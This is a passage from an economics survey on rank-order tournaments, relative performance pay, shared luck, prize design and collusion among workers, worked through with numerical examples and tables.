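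| Wealth | Variance of luck | Best piece rate, as published | Best tournament, as published | Piece rate of 1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.012155 | 5.012465 | 5.012478 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.012100 | 5.012295 | 5.012422 |
| 100 | 3 | 5.011940 | 5.011925 | 5.012298 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 2.524665 | 2.524725 | 2.524828 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 2.524616 | 2.524575 | 2.524779 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.524237 | 2.523437 | 2.524391 |

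In the published figures, the richer worker prefers the tournament when the variance of luck is below about 3, and the poorer worker only when it is below 0.2. Lazear and Rosen inferred that rich workers may choose tournaments while poor ones choose piece rates. If workers in tournaments also earn more on average, this sorting would help explain why the distribution of income has a long tail at the top.

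However, the published piece-rate figures appear to be wrong. With wealth of 100 and a piece rate of 1, the worker's income after effort is 100.5 plus luck. If luck has a variance of 1, half the square root of that income averages 5.012422, which is more than the tournament gives him. The same calculation favors the piece rate in every row. The published figures are too low by about 6 parts in 100,000, which is roughly the chance that a normal variable lands more than four standard deviations from its mean, so the original computation probably left out the tails of the distribution.

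The formulas support the same conclusion. The tournament makes income steadier only if the variance of luck exceeds about 113 for the richer worker (r = 0.005) or 28 for the poorer one (r = 0.02), and both thresholds are far above any variance in the table. Below them, the tournament gives the worker a lower average income and more risk. This does not rule out that a tournament can be the better scheme under declining risk aversion, but the table is poor evidence that it is.

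Lazear and Rosen's stronger argument for paying risk-averse workers by rank is that common shocks cancel out when the principal compares two workers. Green and Stokey examined this advantage in detail. The table leaves it out because its workers share no luck. Without common shocks, a worker faces less risk against a fixed standard than against an opponent, because only the worker's own luck matters. In the example with σ = 1, a bonus for producing more than 1 would need a pay gap of only 2.51 between passing and failing, compared with 3.54 between winning and losing. But the principal must be able to measure output against the standard.

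### Stronger and weaker contestants

Suppose some workers find effort easier than others. Strong workers have the cost e²/2 and should work at e = 1, while weak workers have the cost e² and should work at e = 0.5. All are risk-neutral, and luck has σ = 1. If workers competed only against their own type, the strong league would pay 2.77 to the winner and −0.77 to the loser, and the weak league would pay 2.27 and −1.27.

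If only the workers know their own type, the weak ones will not stay in their league. A weak worker who stays gets 0.25 on average after the cost of effort. If he enters the strong league and still works at 0.5, his chance of winning falls from 50 to 36 percent, but both prizes are 0.5 higher, so he gets 0.26. This gain is small, but the firm loses substantially. Once he adjusts his effort to the strong league, the firm pays 2 in prizes there for an expected output of about 1.47. Lazear and Rosen proved that whatever effort a worker chooses, he expects more prize money in the stronger league. Piece rates avoid this problem because a worker who produces less earns less.

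Letting workers of different abilities compete in one league distorts effort. A worker's incentive depends on how likely a close contest is, and contests are closest between equals. If most contestants are strong, a strong worker usually meets an equal and a weak one usually doesn't, so the same prizes motivate the strong worker more. Lazear and Rosen found that, unless the two types are equally numerous, one works too hard and the other too little. A league for strong workers could keep weak ones out by widening the gap between its prizes, but its members would then work too hard.

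This may be why firms look at credentials and past performance before they let someone compete. Lazear and Rosen compare some employers to minor leagues, which run contests among young workers who don't yet know how good they are. Knockout rounds can also find the most able person for the top job, because winners tend to be more able than losers and go on to compete against other winners.

When everyone knows who is strong, the organiser can give the weaker player a head start. In the example, a full head start of 0.5 would make the match even. But the strong player would refuse, because each player would receive 0.75 on average before the cost of effort and he can get 1 in his own league. With no head start, the weak player would refuse, because he would expect about 0.23 and can get 0.5 in his own league. Lazear and Rosen show that both accept a head start of roughly half the difference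 in output. With a head start of 0.25 and a prize spread of 3.60, the strong player wins 57 percent of the time, each gets about what his own league would pay him, and both work efficiently. The organiser can get the same result without a head start by offering the weaker player better prizes.

### When ranks are easier to use than output

With risk-neutral workers and no pay floor, tournaments and piece rates perform equally well, so practical matters can decide between them. Lazear and Rosen's main practical argument for tournaments is that ranking workers can cost less than measuring how much each one produced. A firm can count a salesperson's sales, and it typically bases pay on them. It can hardly calculate what each of ten managers would add to profits as chief executive, but it can compare their performance in their present jobs.

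Lazear and Rosen used tournament theory to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills cannot have tripled overnight. In their account, the salary is a prize that motivates everyone who still hopes to win it, so it may be a poor measure of what the president produces.

With limited liability, a tournament must save a lot on measurement to be cheaper than separate bonuses. In the two-agent example, the wholesaler could pay one prize to the salesperson with the better result and toss a coin if they tie. Each wins half the time if both work, and an agent who idles cuts his chance to 0.35. The prize must therefore be at least 1/0.15 = 6.67, whereas separate bonuses get the same work done for 4 on average.

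Fleckinger and colleagues calculate how bad her measurements must be before this reverses. Suppose she can always tell who did better when the results differ, but sometimes mistakes two failures for two successes. This makes separate bonuses more expensive but does not affect the tournament. If the salespeople's luck is independent, the tournament is cheaper only if she misreads more than 71 percent of double failures. If their luck is as closely correlated as the example allows (γ = 0.12), the threshold is still 59 percent.

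A tournament can also help when the agents distrust the principal. If she alone judges their work, she saves 3.33 each time she calls a success a failure, and agents who expect this won't work for the bonus. Malcomson (1984), in *Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets*, observed that ranking can provide incentives even where nobody can enforce pay for individual performance. The principal commits to a fixed prize fund and has to pay it to somebody, so she saves nothing by underrating everyone's work.

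A similar commitment is wasteful with only one agent. As Fleckinger and colleagues recount, Bentley MacLeod showed that a principal who judges a single agent subjectively must give up the same sum whatever she reports, and destroy the money when the agent does worst. Madhav Rajan and Stefan Reichelstein later noted that she can instead give the money to a second agent, if there is one, which also strengthens his incentive to work. But a fixed fund does not stop her from awarding the prize to a friend, so the agents still have to trust the ranking.

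### Contests with several rounds

Promotion usually happens in stages. In a knockout contest, the winner of an early round gets a larger guaranteed prize and the right to play on. Rosen (1986), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, showed that this right encourages effort early on but loses its value as the final approaches. The top prize must therefore be especially large to keep the finalists working.

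Suppose four agents play two semi-finals and a final, with fresh luck of σ = 1 in each match. For everyone to work at e = 1 in every match, winning must be worth 3.54 more than losing. No match follows the final, so first prize must exceed second prize by 3.54. A semi-final winner is sure of at least second prize and has an even chance of 3.54 more, which is worth 1.77, but effort in the final costs him 0.5. Playing the final is therefore worth 1.27 to him on top of second prize, so second prize needs to exceed a losing semi-finalist's prize by only 3.54 − 1.27 = 2.27.

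If the prizes add up to the expected output of 6, the winner gets 5.29, the runner-up 1.75 and each losing semi-finalist −0.52. Each earlier round added to the tournament would create another step of 2.27, while the last step would stay at 3.54. The jump in pay at the top of a hierarchy can therefore be larger than any other, even if the work there is no harder and the contestants are equally able. Economists later used professional golf to test whether larger prizes bring more effort.

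### How many prizes to give

In a single round with more than two risk-neutral contestants, Lazear and Rosen's model does not determine most of the prizes, since many sets of prizes lead to the same effort. The choice of prizes matters if the principal has a fixed budget and cannot charge the losers. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, solved this problem for n identical, risk-neutral agents and a principal who wants to maximize effort.

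Their solution divides the budget equally among the top r agents and gives the rest nothing. The best r depends on the failure rate of luck, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f is the density of one agent's luck and F is its cumulative distribution. The failure rate measures what share of the agents whose luck is at least x have luck barely above x. When it is high, agents at that level are close together, so a little more effort can change their ranking.

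If the failure rate rises with x, as it does for normally distributed luck, competition is tightest at the top, and the whole budget should go to the winner. If the failure rate falls, as it does for power laws, the leader tends to be too far ahead for anyone to catch by working a little harder. Effort is more likely to matter lower down, so the best scheme gives equal prizes to everyone except the agent who comes last. If luck is exponentially distributed, the failure rate is constant, and every way of dividing the budget works equally well provided the last agent gets nothing.

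Splitting the prize money can raise effort substantially when luck has a heavy upper tail. Suppose there are ten agents, a budget of 1, an effort cost of e²/2, and luck with the very heavy-tailed density 1/x² for x above 1. With a single prize, each agent's effort is 2/110, or about 0.018. With nine equal prizes, it is 10/110, or about 0.091, which is five times as much for the same money. Drugov and Ryvkin see this as a case for sharing prizes in finance and creative work, where outcomes often have heavy tails, because sharing would both strengthen incentives and reduce inequality.

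Many heavy-tailed distributions have a failure rate that first rises and then falls. For these, the best number of prizes lies between the extremes and grows with the number of contestants. Drugov and Ryvkin find that, for two such Burr distributions, a contest among ten agents should have three prizes in one case and four or five in the other. If luck is symmetric, fewer than half of the agents should receive a prize, so in a contest among three or four, the winner should take everything.

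A principal may not know what kind of luck her agents face. Drugov and Ryvkin (2025), in *Robust Tournaments*, look for the prizes that produce the most effort in the worst case, when the principal knows only a limit on how spread out luck can be (measured by its entropy). If all the incentives sit at one rank, the worst case is luck that makes close contests rare at that rank. The safest prizes therefore spread incentives over the whole ranking, though the winner still gets far more than anyone else. With three agents, the winner gets 91 percent of the budget and the runner-up gets the rest. With ten, the winner gets 43 percent, the next three get 12 percent each, and only the last gets nothing.

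Giving all the prize money to the winner does little harm in the smallest contests but can do great harm in larger ones. With quadratic effort costs, it can lower worst-case effort by at most 7 percent with three agents, but by up to 36 percent with four and 99 percent with ten. In a very large contest, an agent who does better than a fraction z of the others should get −ln(1 − z) times the average prize. This is 0.7 times the average for an agent in the middle and 4.6 times for one who beats 99 percent of the others.

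The best number of prizes also depends on the contestants and the rules. *The psychology of prizes* (2024) finds that when agents feel losses more strongly than equal gains, the best number of equal top prizes never falls, and may rise, as this aversion grows, whatever the distribution of luck. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) finds that a principal who also sets a minimum standard can give everything to the winner as long as the failure rate is increasing above that standard, even if it is decreasing below it.

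Contestants may also drop out, much as the agents gave up when σ was 0.2. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) analyses a contest with many agents and equal prizes for the best performers. At some level of effort, an agent's cost equals its expected prize. If the failure rate at the winning cutoff is higher than c′/c (marginal cost divided by cost) at that level, the prizes lead agents to work harder than that. Some then stay out, and the effort lost exceeds the extra effort of those who compete.

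All these results take luck as given, but a fund manager or a researcher can often choose a safer or a riskier project. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin study agents who can add any noise to their effort as long as it averages zero. They report that giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected effort for a broad class of cost functions. The case for sharing prizes when luck has heavy tails is therefore strongest where agents cannot choose their own risks.

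## Theory of when one agent's pay should depend on another's result

A tournament makes each agent's pay depend on how its rivals do. This helps the principal only if she can learn something about the agent's own effort from the rivals' results. Otherwise, it exposes the agent to the rivals' luck for no gain.

### The informativeness principle

An agent's pay should depend on information beyond his own result if and only if that information reveals something about his effort that his result does not. Holmström and Steven Shavell each published this general rule in 1979, for a principal with one agent. Economists call it the informativeness principle.

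In his lecture, Holmström illustrates it with burglary insurance. A householder can take precautions that make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is therefore some evidence of carelessness, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. Under the best policy, the householder pays a fixed deductible after any break-in and the insurer covers the rest, however large the loss.

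The principle follows from a formula for the best contract. Suppose a risk-averse agent can either work or idle. For any set of results, let l be their probability if he works divided by their probability if he idles. If the principal wants him to work, his best pay w after those results satisfies

1/u′(w) = A + B(1 − 1/l).

Here u′(w) is the value to the agent of a little more money when he already gets w, and A and B are positive constants. Extra money matters less to him as he gets more of it, so the left-hand side rises with w, and pay is higher when l is higher. The results affect pay only through l. The principal should therefore use a peer's result if and only if it changes l, however noisy it is, though a small change in l justifies only a small change in pay.

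Nalebuff and Stiglitz give a short proof in *Prizes and incentives* that uninformative comparisons waste money. Suppose an agent's satisfaction is the square root of his pay, and a successful agent gets 9 if his peer fails and 1 if his peer succeeds. The peer is equally likely to succeed or fail, whatever the agent does. After a success, the agent's satisfaction averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the principal pays 5 on average. If she instead paid him 4 for every success, his satisfaction would still be 2, so he would work just as hard, and she would save an average of 1 per success.

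A peer's result can change l in two ways. The agent's own effort may affect it, as when one retailer's advertising brings customers to another. It may also reveal luck that the two agents share, which helps the principal judge how much the agent's effort contributed to his own result. Basing pay on a peer's result for this second reason seems to break the accountants' controllability principle, which holds that a person's pay should depend only on what he controls. Holmström replies that an agent's own output already depends on things outside his control. Anything correlated with those things can help the principal remove their effect from the measure.

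Holmström drew a blunt conclusion in 1982: "Competition per se is worthless." In his model, comparing agents has value only because it extracts information.

### Removing shared luck

The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* include a model in which the size of this gain is easy to calculate. Two risk-averse agents each produce output equal to their effort plus luck. Suppose effort costs e²/2, luck has variance 1, and the agents' risk aversion is r = 2. The correlation between their luck, ρ, is 0.8, as it would be, for example, if each agent's luck were his own shock plus half of the other's.

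The principal pays each agent a fixed sum, plus k times his own output, plus m times the other's output. An agent gains k from each unit he adds, so he chooses e = k. He can't affect the other's output, so m has no effect on his effort, and the principal can choose it purely to steady his pay. The variance of his pay is

k² + m² + 2ρkm,

which is smallest when m = −ρk. The best share of his own output is then

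k = 1 / (1 + r(1 − ρ²)).

With ρ = 0.8, this gives k = 0.58 and m = −0.47. The agent's pay falls by 0.47 for each unit his peer produces, because a peer's high output is evidence that both had good luck. If the principal ignored the peer, k would be only 0.33. Comparing the agents raises the surplus per agent from 0.167 to 0.291, while the first best is 0.5.

The comparison removes 64 percent of the variance in pay for any given k. At the old share of 0.33, this would raise the surplus by 0.071. The principal gains another 0.053 by using the steadier measure to strengthen incentives. The agent's pay then varies slightly more than it did without the comparison, but he works much harder.

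If ρ were −0.8, the best m would be +0.47 and the surplus would be the same. An agent whose peer did well would then probably have had bad luck, and the principal should pay him more to offset it. A stronger correlation of either sign makes the comparison more valuable, but the agents should compete when the correlation is positive and share rewards when it is negative.

Holmström showed in 1982 that a principal with more than two agents can often base each agent's pay on his own output and the group's average, without a complicated formula that uses every result separately. If a common shock and the agents' separate luck are both normally distributed, these two figures contain all the useful information about the agent's effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz compare this to an exam. In a large class, the average mark shows how hard the exam was, and the marks of particular classmates add no further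 information.

The table extends the example to larger groups whose members share a common shock, which accounts for 0.8 of the variance of each agent's luck. It also includes a cruder scheme that pays two agents by the plain difference between their outputs.

| Pay depends on | Weight on own output | Weight on peers' average output | Surplus per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.167 |
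| Difference between two outputs | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.278 |
| Best mix, one peer | 0.58 | −0.47 | 0.291 |
| Best mix, nine peers | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.346 |
| Best mix, very many peers | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.357 |

Comparing each agent with nine peers achieves most of the possible gain. Even with very many peers, the surplus stays below 0.5, because each agent still bears his own luck. Paying on the simple difference between an agent's result and a peer's does nearly as well here as the best mix of the two. If ρ were below 0.5, it would do worse than separate pay, because it would add more of the peer's own luck than the shared luck it removed.

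Regulators use such comparisons. Fleckinger and colleagues describe how Ofwat, the water regulator in England and Wales, sets price caps for individual companies using statistical models of the whole industry.

Removing shared luck from pay can also do harm when agents should respond to that luck. Holmström gives the example of oil executives, who would have less reason to adjust their investment to the oil price if their pay excluded its whole effect. Magill and Quinzii (2006) write that the usual advice to "factor out" a common shock comes from specific examples in which the shock is just added to output.

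### Tournaments against individual contracts

A tournament uses only part of the information in the agents' results, since it ignores the margins. Green and Stokey asked when this crude comparison is still better than none. In their model a risk-neutral principal employs identical risk-averse agents, and each agent's output includes a shock that is the same for all of them. The agents may know something about the shock before they choose their effort, as salespeople may know local conditions better than the head office does. Green and Stokey compared the best tournament with the best individual contract of any shape, and proved three results:

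- Without a common shock, individual contracts beat tournaments, however many agents there are. The principal can replace the prizes with a contract that gives each level of output the average satisfaction it would have earned in the tournament. Incentives stay the same and the agents bear less risk.
- If the common shock is diffuse enough, the tournament wins. The shock moves everyone's output equally and so never changes the ranking, which means that neither effort nor the cost of the prizes depends on it. Under an individual contract, output becomes such poor evidence of effort that the best the principal can do is pay a flat wage and accept that nobody works.
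- With many agents, the tournament filters out the shock almost completely. It does nearly as well as a principal who could observe the shock directly, because an agent's place among a thousand others shows very accurately how he did apart from the shock.

The principal can also design the tournament without knowing how the shock is distributed. Green and Stokey consider this an advantage when conditions keep changing.

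Their shock adds the same amount to everyone's output, regardless of effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz instead studied a common shock that changes how productive effort is. An agent's output is θe plus his own luck, where e is his effort and θ is the same for everyone and averages 1. Agents see θ before they choose their effort, but the principal never sees it. In the first best, agents work harder when θ is high.

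A tournament with fixed prizes produces this pattern automatically. When θ is high, an hour's work has more effect on an agent's chance of winning, so all the agents work harder for the same prizes. A piece rate also rewards effort more when θ is high, but a good year makes a risk-averse worker richer, so he values further income less. His effort therefore responds less and may even fall. Nalebuff and Stiglitz call this advantage of tournaments flexibility. Pay based on the ratio of an agent's output to a large group's average lacks it when agents have little luck of their own, because effort then doesn't respond to θ at all.

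They also worked out when a tournament beats a linear piece rate for workers who are only slightly risk-averse. If effort costs e²/2 and each agent's own luck is normal with standard deviation σ, their condition becomes

Var(θ²) > (π − 1)σ².

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Then Var(θ²) is 1, and the tournament is better if σ is below 0.68. But if σ is below about 0.65, an agent would rather give up in good years, when the others are working hardest, and the equilibrium fails. In this example, the tournament therefore has an advantage only in the narrow range of σ between about 0.65 and 0.68.

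For some distributions of luck, Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that a tournament beats the best linear piece rate even if θ never varies. This fits Green and Stokey's result for agents who share no luck, because a linear piece rate is not always the best individual contract. The two papers differ more on large groups, since Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that when the common shock changes the productivity of effort, even a tournament with many different prizes cannot in general reproduce the incentives of a general contract based on output. Green and Stokey's result for many agents therefore depends on the shock being additive.

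Two changes can improve a tournament. The principal can treat close results as ties and award the larger prize only to an agent who wins by a set margin. In the earlier example with σ = 1 and first-best effort, a required margin of 1 makes each agent's income about a fifth less variable, even after she enlarges the prizes to keep effort unchanged. In a large group, she can also punish the last agent instead of rewarding the first, provided agents can afford the penalty. Among a hundred agents, one who idles gives up only a small chance of coming first but is very likely to come last.

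In a more general analysis, *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, Mookherjee (1984) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for individual contracts to be optimal, for tournaments to be optimal, and for the principal to reach the first best. These conditions all assume that the agents play the Nash equilibrium the principal intends, and he discussed problems with that assumption. The assumption matters more with several agents than with one, because a peer's result depends on how hard the peer chose to work. A principal who misjudges the peer's effort will also misread what the peer's result reveals about the agent.

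### The schemes compared in the two-agent example

The wholesaler's two salespeople are risk-neutral but cannot pay fines. Fleckinger and colleagues prove that her cheapest scheme pays each salesperson only after the results with the highest l. Since effort costs him 1, his expected pay is then 1/(1 − 1/l).

Suppose γ is 0.06, so that the salespeople's luck is positively correlated, and compare what an agent's success reveals in different circumstances when his peer works:

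- He succeeds while his peer fails with probability 0.18 if he works and 0.06 if he idles, so l = 3.
- Both succeed with probability 0.42 if he works and 0.24 if he idles, so l = 1.75.
- Ignoring his peer, he succeeds with probability 0.6 if he works and 0.3 if he idles, so l = 2.

An agent's success is the best evidence of effort when the other agent fails, so the wholesaler should pay a bonus only in that case. The bonus must be 8.33, and she pays it with probability 0.18, so each agent costs her 1.5 on average, compared with 2 under separate bonuses. If γ is −0.06, the best evidence of effort is that both agents succeed. She should then pay each agent 5.56 only when both succeed, which costs her an average of 1.67 per agent.

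| Expected pay per agent | γ = −0.06 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bonus of 3.33 for any success | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Collective bonus of 5.56 if both succeed | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Relative bonus of 8.33 for a lone success | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tournament with a prize of 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Choosing the wrong kind of comparison is worse than making none. When γ is zero, the peer's result is uninformative, and the choice between bonuses makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent. When γ is at the other extreme, 0.12, an idle agent never succeeds when his working peer fails. A lone success then proves that the agent worked, and the relative bonus costs the wholesaler only 1 per agent, which leaves no rent.

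Risk-averse agents would get less extreme contracts with the same ordering of pay across outcomes. If γ is positive, an agent earns the most when he alone succeeds, less when both succeed, still less when both fail, and the least when only his peer succeeds. If γ is negative, he earns the most when both succeed and the least when both fail.

The tournament is expensive because the wholesaler pays the prize even after a tie, which is weak evidence about either salesperson's effort. It also costs the same whatever γ is, so the wholesaler gains nothing from a stronger common shock.

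The tournament can still be cheaper than separate bonuses if the wholesaler often mistakes a double failure for a double success. Such mistakes force her to raise the individual bonus, because failure no longer reliably means losing it. If β is the probability of the mistake, Fleckinger and colleagues' condition for the tournament to be cheaper is

β/(1 − β) > (1 − p)/((1 − p)² + γ),

where p is an agent's chance of success if it works, here 0.6. With γ = 0.06, β must be above about 0.65. At that point the individual bonus has risen from 3.33 to about 4.5, and its expected cost to about 3.33.

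This is a weak argument for tournaments. The principal would have to misread almost two in three double failures. Even then, she could use the relative bonus, which would still cost 1.5 because it pays only for a lone success, which she always reads correctly.

### When one agent's work affects the other's result

So far, neither agent's work has affected the other's chances of success. Fleckinger and colleagues describe two retailers who sell a manufacturer's goods in the same place. If their products go together, one retailer's promotion brings customers to the other, so their efforts are complements. If both sell the same product, one retailer's promotion takes customers from the other, so their efforts are substitutes.

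If the agents' luck is independent, collective pay is best when their efforts are complements, and relative pay is best when they are substitutes. Suppose a salesperson who works succeeds with probability 0.6 if his colleague also works, but only 0.5 if his colleague idles. His success is evidence that his colleague worked, so it should raise the colleague's pay. Paying each agent a bonus of 4.76 when both succeed costs the wholesaler an average of 1.71 per agent, compared with 2 for individual bonuses and 2.67 for a relative bonus.

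Now suppose his chance rises to 0.7 when his colleague idles. His failure is then evidence that his colleague worked. A bonus of 6.67 for a lone success costs 1.6 per agent, while a collective bonus costs 2.4.

Shared luck favours relative pay and complementary efforts favour collective pay, and the two effects can cancel out. They do if the efforts are complements as above and γ is 0.06. Working rather than idling then doubles the probability of a joint success, from 0.21 to 0.42, and of a lone success, from 0.09 to 0.18. If the agent succeeds, the peer's result gives no further evidence of whether he worked, so every kind of bonus costs 2. Correlation between agents' results is therefore not enough to justify relative pay.

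Effort may also affect the correlation. Suppose the salespeople share luck only if both work, perhaps because they then visit the same trade fairs, so that γ is 0.06 if both work and zero otherwise. A joint success now has probability 0.42 if an agent works and 0.18 if he idles, while a lone success has probability 0.18 if he works and 0.12 if he idles. The collective bonus costs 1.75 and the relative bonus costs 3, even though the agents' results are positively correlated when both work. In *Correlation and relative performance evaluation*, Fleckinger found more generally that when effort affects how results depend on each other, the best scheme tends to mix relative and collective pay. He concluded that the common view that more correlation calls for more competition is not robust.

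### When the principal sees only the total

If the wholesaler learns only how many orders came in, she can't tell which salesperson won a single order, so she can't pay relative or individual bonuses. When γ is −0.06, this limit costs her nothing, because the best scheme pays only when both succeed, and she can infer that from a total of two orders. The same is true when the efforts are complements and the agents share no luck. Fleckinger and colleagues prove that seeing only the total costs the principal nothing whenever one of these forces makes collective pay optimal.

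When γ is 0.06, however, she would have to use the collective bonus at 2.33 per agent instead of the relative bonus at 1.5, so she would pay up to 0.83 per agent to learn who won which order. The proof assumes that both agents work, but a collective bonus can leave both idle if each expects the other to idle, so individual results may also be worth having when collective pay is best.

This result differs from Holmström's theorem on teams, in which hidden contributions make the first best impossible. His partners must divide exactly what they produce, while the wholesaler can pay more or less than the orders are worth. She also falls short of the first best because she pays rent, but when collective pay is optimal, seeing each agent's result would not reduce that rent.

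Similar reasoning can apply when no court will enforce the bonuses and the principal keeps her promises only to preserve the relationship. *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* finds that if only total output is visible, the best scheme pays each agent a bonus when the total exceeds a threshold. If the agents' outputs are negatively correlated, a larger team can be considerably more efficient.

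### Envy, overconfidence and outside offers

If agents care about each other's pay, the principal has another reason to make one agent's pay depend on another's result, even when their results are independent. Fleckinger and colleagues use a model by Hideshi Itoh in which an agent loses α for each unit he is paid less than his peer and λα for each unit he is paid more. He dislikes being ahead if λ is positive and enjoys it if λ is negative.

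In the two-agent example with γ = 0, agents with α = 0.1 and λ = 0 are mildly envious. Each has an extra reason to work, because working makes his peer less likely to collect the bonus alone. The relative bonus can therefore fall from 8.33 to 7.25, and its cost per agent from 2 to 1.74. A collective bonus still costs 2, because both agents always receive the same amount. But if α exceeds about 0.29, the disutility from envy would exceed the agent's rent, and he would refuse the job unless the principal paid more.

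Dislike of being ahead has the opposite effect, since it makes a lone success less attractive. In this model it makes collective pay cheaper only if λ is greater than p/(1 − p). When p is 0.6, λ must exceed 1.5, which would mean that agents mind being ahead more than being behind. When p is 0.4, λ need only exceed 0.67. Collective pay is therefore most likely to suit agents who strongly dislike inequality and whose work often fails.

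Linking one agent's pay to another's result can also be profitable for the principal when the agent misjudges his peer's chance of success. Suppose a working peer succeeds with probability 0.6. An agent who thinks the probability is 0.5 will work for a relative bonus of 6.67, paid only if he succeeds and his peer fails, which costs the principal 1.6 on average. An agent who thinks it is 0.7 will work for a collective bonus of 4.76, paid only if both succeed, which costs her 1.71 on average. In both cases she saves money because the agent expects to be paid more often than he will be.

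Competition from other employers may push an employer back towards individual pay. A salesperson who can take his customers elsewhere must get at least what his orders would earn him there. The relative bonus pays him nothing when both he and his colleague succeed, so he might leave just when his order is valuable. When managers work mainly for their reputations, their talents have something in common, and employers look at everyone's record, one manager's success also improves the others' reputations. Each then has some reason to leave the hard work to the rest.

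## Theory of collusion, sabotage and unwanted equilibria

The comparisons so far assume that each agent takes the others' efforts as given and makes no deals with them. But colleagues who see each other every day may agree to work less hard and share any bonuses.

### Agreements to idle

In the two-agent example with γ = 0.06, the wholesaler's cheapest scheme pays a salesperson 8.33 if he wins an order and his colleague doesn't. The table shows each salesperson's expected pay minus his cost of effort, with the first salesperson's figure first.

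| | Second agent works | Second agent idles |
|---|---|---|
| First agent works | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| First agent idles | 0.5, 2 | 1.25, 1.25 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier. Working never leaves an agent worse off, and it earns him an extra 0.75 if his colleague idles, yet both would be better off if both idled.

The agents would not keep a promise to idle, but they can make a side-contract about results, even if neither can see how hard the other works. Suppose they agree that a lone winner gives 2.5 of his bonus to the loser. An agent who works is now more likely to owe this payment and less likely to receive it, so he does no better by working, whatever his colleague does. Both idle and expect 1.25 each, and the wholesaler pays for effort she doesn't get.

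To make this deal unattractive, she needs a bonus b large enough that both prefer working to idling together:

0.18b − 1 ≥ 0.15b, that is, b ≥ 33.3.

Her expected pay per agent rises from 1.5 to 6, so individual bonuses, at 2 per agent, are much cheaper. The relative bonus has to be so large because a lone success is only slightly more likely when both work than when both idle. If a salesperson who works succeeded with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, a lone success would be no more likely when both work, and no bonus would be large enough.

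Even a bonus of 33.3 does not prevent collusion, because this calculation considers only the deal in which both agents idle. Suppose they agree to split any bonus equally, and only one of them works. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 0.42, compared with 0.36 if both work. The agent who works expects 6 after the cost of his effort and the one who idles expects 7, while each would expect 5 if both worked. Neither gains by changing his effort, so the deal is stable. A larger bonus makes the deal more attractive, so in this example no bonus for a lone success is safe from side-contracts. Individual bonuses are safe, because one agent's work does not affect the other's pay.

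If agents can't see each other's effort, their side-contracts never benefit the principal. They can only base such contracts on results that she sees too, so she could have written the same payments into her own contract. Side-contracts can be harmless, as with a collective bonus when γ is negative, because the pair already does best when both agents work.

When agents are risk-averse, the principal wants to pay an agent who succeeds alone more than one who fails alone, but the agents want to insure each other against this difference. If they do, she has to provide incentives in a more expensive way. Fleckinger and colleagues trace this point to several papers, including Holmström and Milgrom (1990) and Itoh (1993).

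### When cooperation helps the principal

Side-contracts can benefit the principal if the agents see each other's effort, because they can then hold each other to working. Suppose the salespeople's results are independent (γ = 0), and they can agree on how hard each will work. The wholesaler offers the pair a joint bonus B if both succeed and nothing otherwise. They prefer working together to idling together if

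0.36B − 2 ≥ 0.09B, that is, B ≥ 7.41.

With a shared bonus of 7.41, the pair is worse off when only one agent works than when both work or both idle. The principal pays each agent 1.33 on average, compared with 2 under individual bonuses. Without a side-contract, neither agent would work for half the bonus, because his effort would raise his expected pay by only 0.67 and cost him 1. With a side-contract, the agents also count what each one's effort adds to the other's half.

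Fleckinger and colleagues compare the two agents to one person doing two jobs. An employer who wants both jobs done well spends less if she pays that person only when both succeed than if she pays for each success separately.

For risk-averse agents, Holmström and Milgrom found in 1990 that the best arrangement depends on how closely the agents' luck is correlated. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, explains their result with a model in which pay is linear in output. Take the earlier numbers, with effort costing e²/2, luck of variance 1 and risk aversion r = 2. If the agents see each other's effort, they can split all their income equally without weakening their incentives, because they enforce effort directly. The pair then bears risk like one person with half their risk aversion, and the principal's best share of total output to give them is

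k = 1 / (1 + r(1 + ρ)/2).

The surplus per agent is half of k. The next table compares this with the best scheme for agents who make no side-contracts.

| Correlation of luck, ρ | Surplus per agent, best pay without side-contracts | Surplus per agent, agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.291 | 0.179 |

With identical agents, cooperation is better whenever ρ is below 0.5, however risk-averse they are. Above 0.5, the principal gains more by using each agent's result to filter luck out of the other's pay, which she can't do if they pool their income. Itoh (1993) showed that cooperation is beneficial in a more general model with independent luck.

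A principal may be able to choose whether her agents cooperate, for instance by giving them a shared office or separate territories. If γ is below about 0.055, the joint bonus with cooperating salespeople costs her less than the relative bonus with salespeople who are kept apart. At γ = 0.06 the joint bonus costs 1.56 per agent and the relative bonus 1.5, so she should keep them apart, though the difference is small. If she can't keep them from making deals, the joint bonus is the better choice here too.

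### Repeated work

Few colleagues could enforce a side-contract in court. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) shows that working together repeatedly can substitute for an enforceable side-contract, because agents can punish a colleague for shirking by shirking later themselves.

Suppose the two salespeople see each other's effort and expect to work together indefinitely. They value a payoff in the next period at δ = 0.9 times the same payoff now. The wholesaler pays each agent a bonus of 3.83 if both succeed, and γ is zero. In any one period, an agent then expects the following after the cost of his effort:

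- 0.38 if both work;
- 0.69 if he idles while his colleague works;
- 0.34 if both idle.

If they worked together only once, each would idle. But suppose both will idle for ever after if either shirks. An agent who shirks gains 0.31 once and then loses about 0.034 in every later period. With δ = 0.9 the future losses just cancel the gain, so both keep working. The threat is credible because, once his colleague idles, an agent would only lose by working alone. The general formula for the bonus is

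b = c / ((p₁ + δp₀)(p₁ − p₀)),

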